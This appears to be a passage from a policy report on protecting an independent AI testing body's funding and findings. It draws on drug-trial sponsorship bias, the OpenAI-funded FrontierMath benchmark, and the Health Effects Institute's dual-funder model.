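The body should first protect confidential data and dangerous test materials, because they remain a risk when money is short. It should then keep investigating serious incidents with models already in public use, because people are exposed to them now. Next come tests before a release, which can't be repeated once the model is out, and the publication of finished results. Long-term research, new standards and conferences can wait. The plan works only if the remaining £3 million of income can pay for these priorities. A donor may have restricted it to conferences, for example, so the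 board needs to ask donors in advance to lift such restrictions in an emergency.

Another organisation must be able to take over the data and methods if the body closes. Test questions have to stay secret, or developers could train their models on them, and contracts with developers may forbid the body from passing on confidential results. Every access agreement should therefore name a successor that may receive the material under the same security rules, such as a national institute in an allied country. The successor should receive updated test software every few months. A developer shouldn't hold the only copy of tests of its own models. A university library can keep the published reports.

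Bridge finance is money that covers a short gap. A loan makes sense when a funder has signed an agreement but pays late, because the body knows how it will repay the lender. If the funder has left for good, a loan only moves the shortfall into the next year, so the body needs a grant instead. A standby funder would need to promise £1.75 million to cover three months of the lost income. The standby funder should belong to a different group from the funder it might replace, and the lawyers should check beforehand that the body may accept its money.

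The plan should tie each step to a date or a sum, so that a hopeful director can't keep postponing it.

| Trigger | What the body does |
|---|---|
| 12 months before the money ends, no signed renewal | Tells other funders, starts looking for a replacement and signs no new commitments that run past the end date |
| 6 months before, still no renewal | Stops hiring, asks the standby funder to confirm its promise and publishes the size of the gap |
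| 3 months before, or one notice period if that is longer | Gives notice to staff whose work isn't on the priority list and sends the successor a current copy of the data |
| The day the money ends | Cuts spending to £6 million and draws on the standby grant |
| Reserves fall to the £2 million closing cost | Gives notice to the remaining staff and begins the transfer to the successor |

Other funders can fill a funding gap only if they know about it, which is a reason to publish it. Publishing it could frighten staff and show a hostile funder that its threat is working, but staff usually hear about such problems anyway. The body can reduce departures by promising a bonus to essential staff who stay until a fixed date.

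If a funder stops paying without warning, the body goes straight to the spending cut and has to pay for notice periods out of its reserve. This is another reason to ask every large funder for a contract that requires at least six months' notice before it stops paying.

The board should rehearse the loss of its largest funder once a year. Staff would try to open the successor's copy of the test software, check that the standby funder's promise is still valid, and use that month's bank balance to recalculate how long the money would last. The rehearsal might take two days and would reveal problems, such as an expired agreement, while the body still has time to fix them.

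## Keeping funders away from findings

A body with five funders and a year's reserves can keep operating if any one funder withdraws. Its findings may still drift towards what a funder would like, because funding can affect research even when no one has threatened to withdraw it. The best evidence of this comes from medicine, where companies pay for many trials of their own products and researchers can compare those trials with other trials.

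### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence for the first finding as moderate quality and for the second as low. Only four papers compared findings on harms, too few to show whether sponsored studies differed.

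The reviewers also checked for common faults in the trials' methods. Sponsored studies did no worse at randomising patients, following them up or reporting the planned outcomes, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which drug. An inspector with a standard checklist would have passed these trials, yet their conclusions matched their results less often than those of other trials. Repeating the measurements, which exposed false readings in Gujarat's pollution audits, wouldn't help much if the sponsor had chosen a comparison that favoured its drug. The reviewers list several ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how it frames the question, analyses the data and presents the conclusions, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017).

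A more innocent explanation is that companies pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. Oostrom (2024) accounted for this in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* by comparing trials of the same antidepressants and antipsychotics under different funders. Wyeth's drug Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs, a manufacturer's sponsorship made its drug look 49% more effective.

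Most of the difference came from unpublished trials. When Oostrom added them to the data, the sponsor's advantage shrank. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require that trials be registered in advance to be published. Other things changed in those years too, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Unpublished trials also help explain why Cochrane's checks found so little, because those checks looked for missing outcomes within published studies.

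Mixed funding may slightly reduce funders' influence on findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those that also had other funders. But companies may pay alone for the trials they feel surest about, so mixed funding may not explain the whole gap.

None of these studies measures bias in AI evaluation, so the 27% and the 49% shouldn't be applied to it. A drug company often runs the trial itself, whereas METR and the AI Security Institute are separate from the developers whose models they test. Developers also want different results from different tests, because a high score in mathematics helps to sell a model, while a high score on a test of bioweapons knowledge could delay its release. Nobody seems to have compared tests of the same AI model under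 different funders, although this would be much quicker than repeating a drug trial. The problem most likely to carry over from drug research is that some trials go unpublished. A developer that pays for ten assessments and publishes only the seven it likes will mislead the public even if all ten were conducted honestly.

### How OpenAI came to own a maths test

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, without naming its sponsor. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. The same day, a new version of Epoch's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. A month later, a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the problem writers still didn't know about the funding.

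Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of OpenAI's funding. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the funder.

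More than 60 mathematicians had contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that they had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and that most believed only Epoch would use them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the LessWrong post that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the source of the money. Epoch later said it could have told contributors that an AI company was involved. Both statements can be true if the contract barred Epoch only from naming the company. Epoch told some contributors but not others, which Besiroglu called a mistake.

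OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Several commenters on LessWrong thought the promise too narrow, because a company can also improve a model by repeatedly testing unfinished versions on the same questions and keeping whatever raises the score. An OpenAI employee said the company had not used the problems to guide o3's development. The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, since the released model differed from the December one, OpenAI may have let the earlier model work longer, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. There is also no sign that Epoch adjusted any result to please its client. The arrangement harmed the contributors, who hadn't agreed to work for OpenAI, and the public's trust in the scores.

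| Problem | Term that would have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The public didn't know who had paid | Epoch may name every funder from the date of signature |
| Contributors didn't know who would see their work | Epoch must tell them who is paying, and who will have access, before they start |
| Only OpenAI could practise on the questions | Epoch keeps ownership and offers every developer the same access |
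| The promise not to train was verbal and narrow | A written ban that also covers testing unfinished models, with a right to inspect OpenAI's records |
| OpenAI announced a score that Epoch couldn't confirm | No announcement until Epoch has tested the model on problems whose solutions the developer hasn't seen |

Epoch has since adopted several of these terms. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' scores. He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access and tell every contributor who was paying. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a later collection of unsolved problems, opens by naming its sponsor, Schmidt Sciences. Epoch sells access to the programs that check the answers and commits to treating all buyers alike.

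The old contract still affects access to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026, states that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI also remains a client of Epoch AI, and in 2026 it paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch AI discloses this. It also discloses that it invests some of its own money in AI and chip companies, an interest that no client contract would reveal.

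Epoch had approached several other funders before OpenAI, so it may have had little power to insist on better terms. But one commenter roughly estimated that the benchmark cost $400,000 to $2 million, and Epoch had received $4.1 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in April 2024. If a donor had set aside money for even part of the benchmark, Epoch could more easily have refused the secrecy clause.

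### Two payers with opposite interests

The Health Effects Institute in Boston has taken industry money under stricter terms since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers founded it to study how emissions affect health, because neither side trusted the other's research. Under the founding arrangement, the EPA and the makers of vehicles and engines each pay half of the core budget. An agency defending a pollution limit may welcome evidence of harm, while a carmaker may welcome a lack of it, so each has a reason to complain if the institute favours the other.

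The institute also divides its scientific work between two committees. The Research Committee chooses and oversees the studies. The Review Committee, which has no part in either task, examines the finished report and writes a commentary that the institute publishes alongside it. Scientists who have backed a study for several years naturally want it to have found something, and the reviewers have no such attachment. One fault Cochrane found in sponsored trials was conclusions that didn't match the results. The commentary is a good remedy for this because it gives readers a second opinion in the same document. The institute's policy is to publish its studies whatever they find, so a funder can't suppress one.

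The institute's best-known work settled a dispute over two studies that the EPA used in 1997 to justify its first limits on fine particles. One of them, Harvard's Six Cities Study, had found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, which included confidential health records. Harvard instead asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. A team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa checked the records, repeated the calculations and tried other statistical methods. In 2000 it reported 28% for the Harvard study and 18% for the other study, which had originally found 17%. It also found that sulphur dioxide was associated with deaths, which complicated the case for blaming particles alone.

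The institute has also published corrections that weakened the case for regulation. In 2002, scientists working on its study of 90 American cities found that the default settings in their statistical software had inflated their estimates. In new analyses that the institute published the next year, the estimated rise in daily deaths for each extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre fell from 0.41% to between 0.21% and 0.27%, depending on the method.

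These cases don't prove that shared funding made the institute fair, because good scientists and open review might have kept it fair with tax money alone. Both committees also answer to one board, so a board that favoured one funder could weaken both. The balance between the funders depends on the EPA wanting pollution limits. Under an administration that wants to loosen them, the government and the carmakers may hope for the same findings.

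The EPA's half is also less secure than it was. It depends on annual appropriations and on the agency's willingness to renew its agreement with the institute. The administration proposed cutting the EPA's budget by more than half for fiscal 2026, and in July 2025 the agency announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development. Congress rejected most of the budget cut, but it can't make the agency value outside research. Federal award records show the EPA's latest payment, which is worth checking before citing the institute as evenly funded. If the EPA stopped paying, the institute would lose that money, and carmakers would be paying most of the core costs of research on car exhaust without EPA funding to balance their influence.

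An AI testing body could copy the two committees cheaply. If five reviewers each spent two days on every one of the invented institute's 18 evaluations, that would take 180 working days a year, less than one full-time job. Their commentary could follow a few weeks after the test results, since the public can't wait years for an opinion on a model already in use. But the Health Effects Institute's scientists can measure city air without a carmaker's permission, an advantage that an AI body lacks.

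### Terms for a statute, grant or contract

A body will hesitate to sue its funder, even over a clear breach of their funding agreement. Publishing the whole agreement lets outsiders notice a breach, and the agreement can give the other funders a right to enforce its terms. Neither step helps much when an institute sits inside a government department, because it can't usefully make a contract with its own minister. CAISI and the AI Security Institute would need these terms in a statute.

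The most important term gives the body the final decision on what it publishes and when. If this term had been in a statute, the 2026 halt to CAISI's publications would have been unlawful. Some findings would help attackers, so the term needs a security exception, which a funder will try to apply too broadly. The law can let a judge or another agency decide what to withhold, and require the body to announce when something has been withheld. A funder can also prevent findings from being produced, for instance by cancelling a test halfway through. Registering tests in advance helps, as it seems to have done with drug trials. If the body lists every test before it starts, using a code for any unreleased model, readers can count the tests that never produced a report.

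Companies need a chance to correct mistakes before publication, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give them one without letting them influence the conclusions. If the fact check has no deadline, a company could block publication by repeatedly asking for more time. Five working days should be enough to fact-check a report on most model tests. The company would see the methods and measurements but not the conclusions, and the body would publish the company's comments with the report. A company that wants delay may send 200 comments on the last afternoon, or claim that an embarrassing figure is confidential. The agreement should define confidential information in advance and let the body answer late comments after publication.

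A funder that can dismiss the director can influence findings without editing any reports. The board should appoint the director for a single fixed term, so that the director never has to please a funder to be reappointed, and should be able to remove the director only for listed reasons such as serious misconduct. Funders' nominees should be a minority on the board. A government could still leave seats empty until the board can't lawfully meet, or abolish the director's post in a reorganisation. To prevent this, members should stay in office until their successors arrive, and a deputy should take over automatically if the director leaves.

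Renewal dates are harder to handle, because a director may hold back a critical report until the funder has decided. A body that publishes one large report a year can schedule it at least three months away from the renewal date. The invented institute can't do this, because it publishes an evaluation about every three weeks. It would do better with a rolling commitment that always guarantees at least a year's money, and with renewals that depend on an outside review of its methods. A funder can still postpone its decision until it has read the next report, unless the agreement renews automatically when the funder misses the date.

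A donor may reasonably pay only for work on biological risks, but the agreement should stop it from paying for a particular answer, whether through a bonus for a good result or a right to end the grant after a bad one. A funder can follow this rule and still influence the findings by choosing the question. Oostrom finds that drug companies tend to test their products against weaker ones, and a developer could similarly pay to have its new model compared with outdated rivals. Funders should therefore name only the subject and let the body choose the tests, comparison models and pass mark.

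Disclosure has to cover more than cash, since OpenAI's access to the problems mattered more than what it paid for them. Within 30 days of signing, the body should publish the amount, the replacement cost of any in-kind support, who owns the results and who can see the data. A funder that wants to stay hidden can send money through an intermediary or split it into small gifts. Epoch lists only donations of $70,000 or more. If a list like this counts each gift separately, ten colleagues at one company could give a total of $600,000 in gifts of $60,000 without appearing on it. The threshold should apply to the yearly total from connected people and firms.

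Declarations are also often incomplete. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* identified 63 studies of meat and health that declared money from the meat industry. Only 33 declared a conflict of interest, and only three said that the sponsor had taken an active part in the design or analysis. Perhaps most of the sponsors stayed out of the work, but readers can't tell whether a sponsor had no role or the study failed to report it. Each report should state what the funder did, even if it had no part in the work.

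Testers who hope to work for a developer have a reason to avoid displeasing it, and those who have just left one may be lenient with former colleagues. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. The body can easily keep new arrivals off their old employer's models for a year or two, but it has less control over people who leave. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop employees from changing jobs. A developer could also get around a ban by hiring a tester through a supplier, or by promising a job that starts when the ban ends.

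The body can at least require testers to report job talks with a developer, and move them off that developer's models when the talks begin. It can also pay departing testers who agree to wait before joining a developer. At the invented institute, six months' salary and benefits for a tester cost about $118,000. If testers stayed two years on average and a third of those who left went to developers, the payments would total about $0.7 million a year, or 3% of the budget. A long unpaid ban on joining developers would cost the institute nothing directly, but many good testers would refuse to work there.
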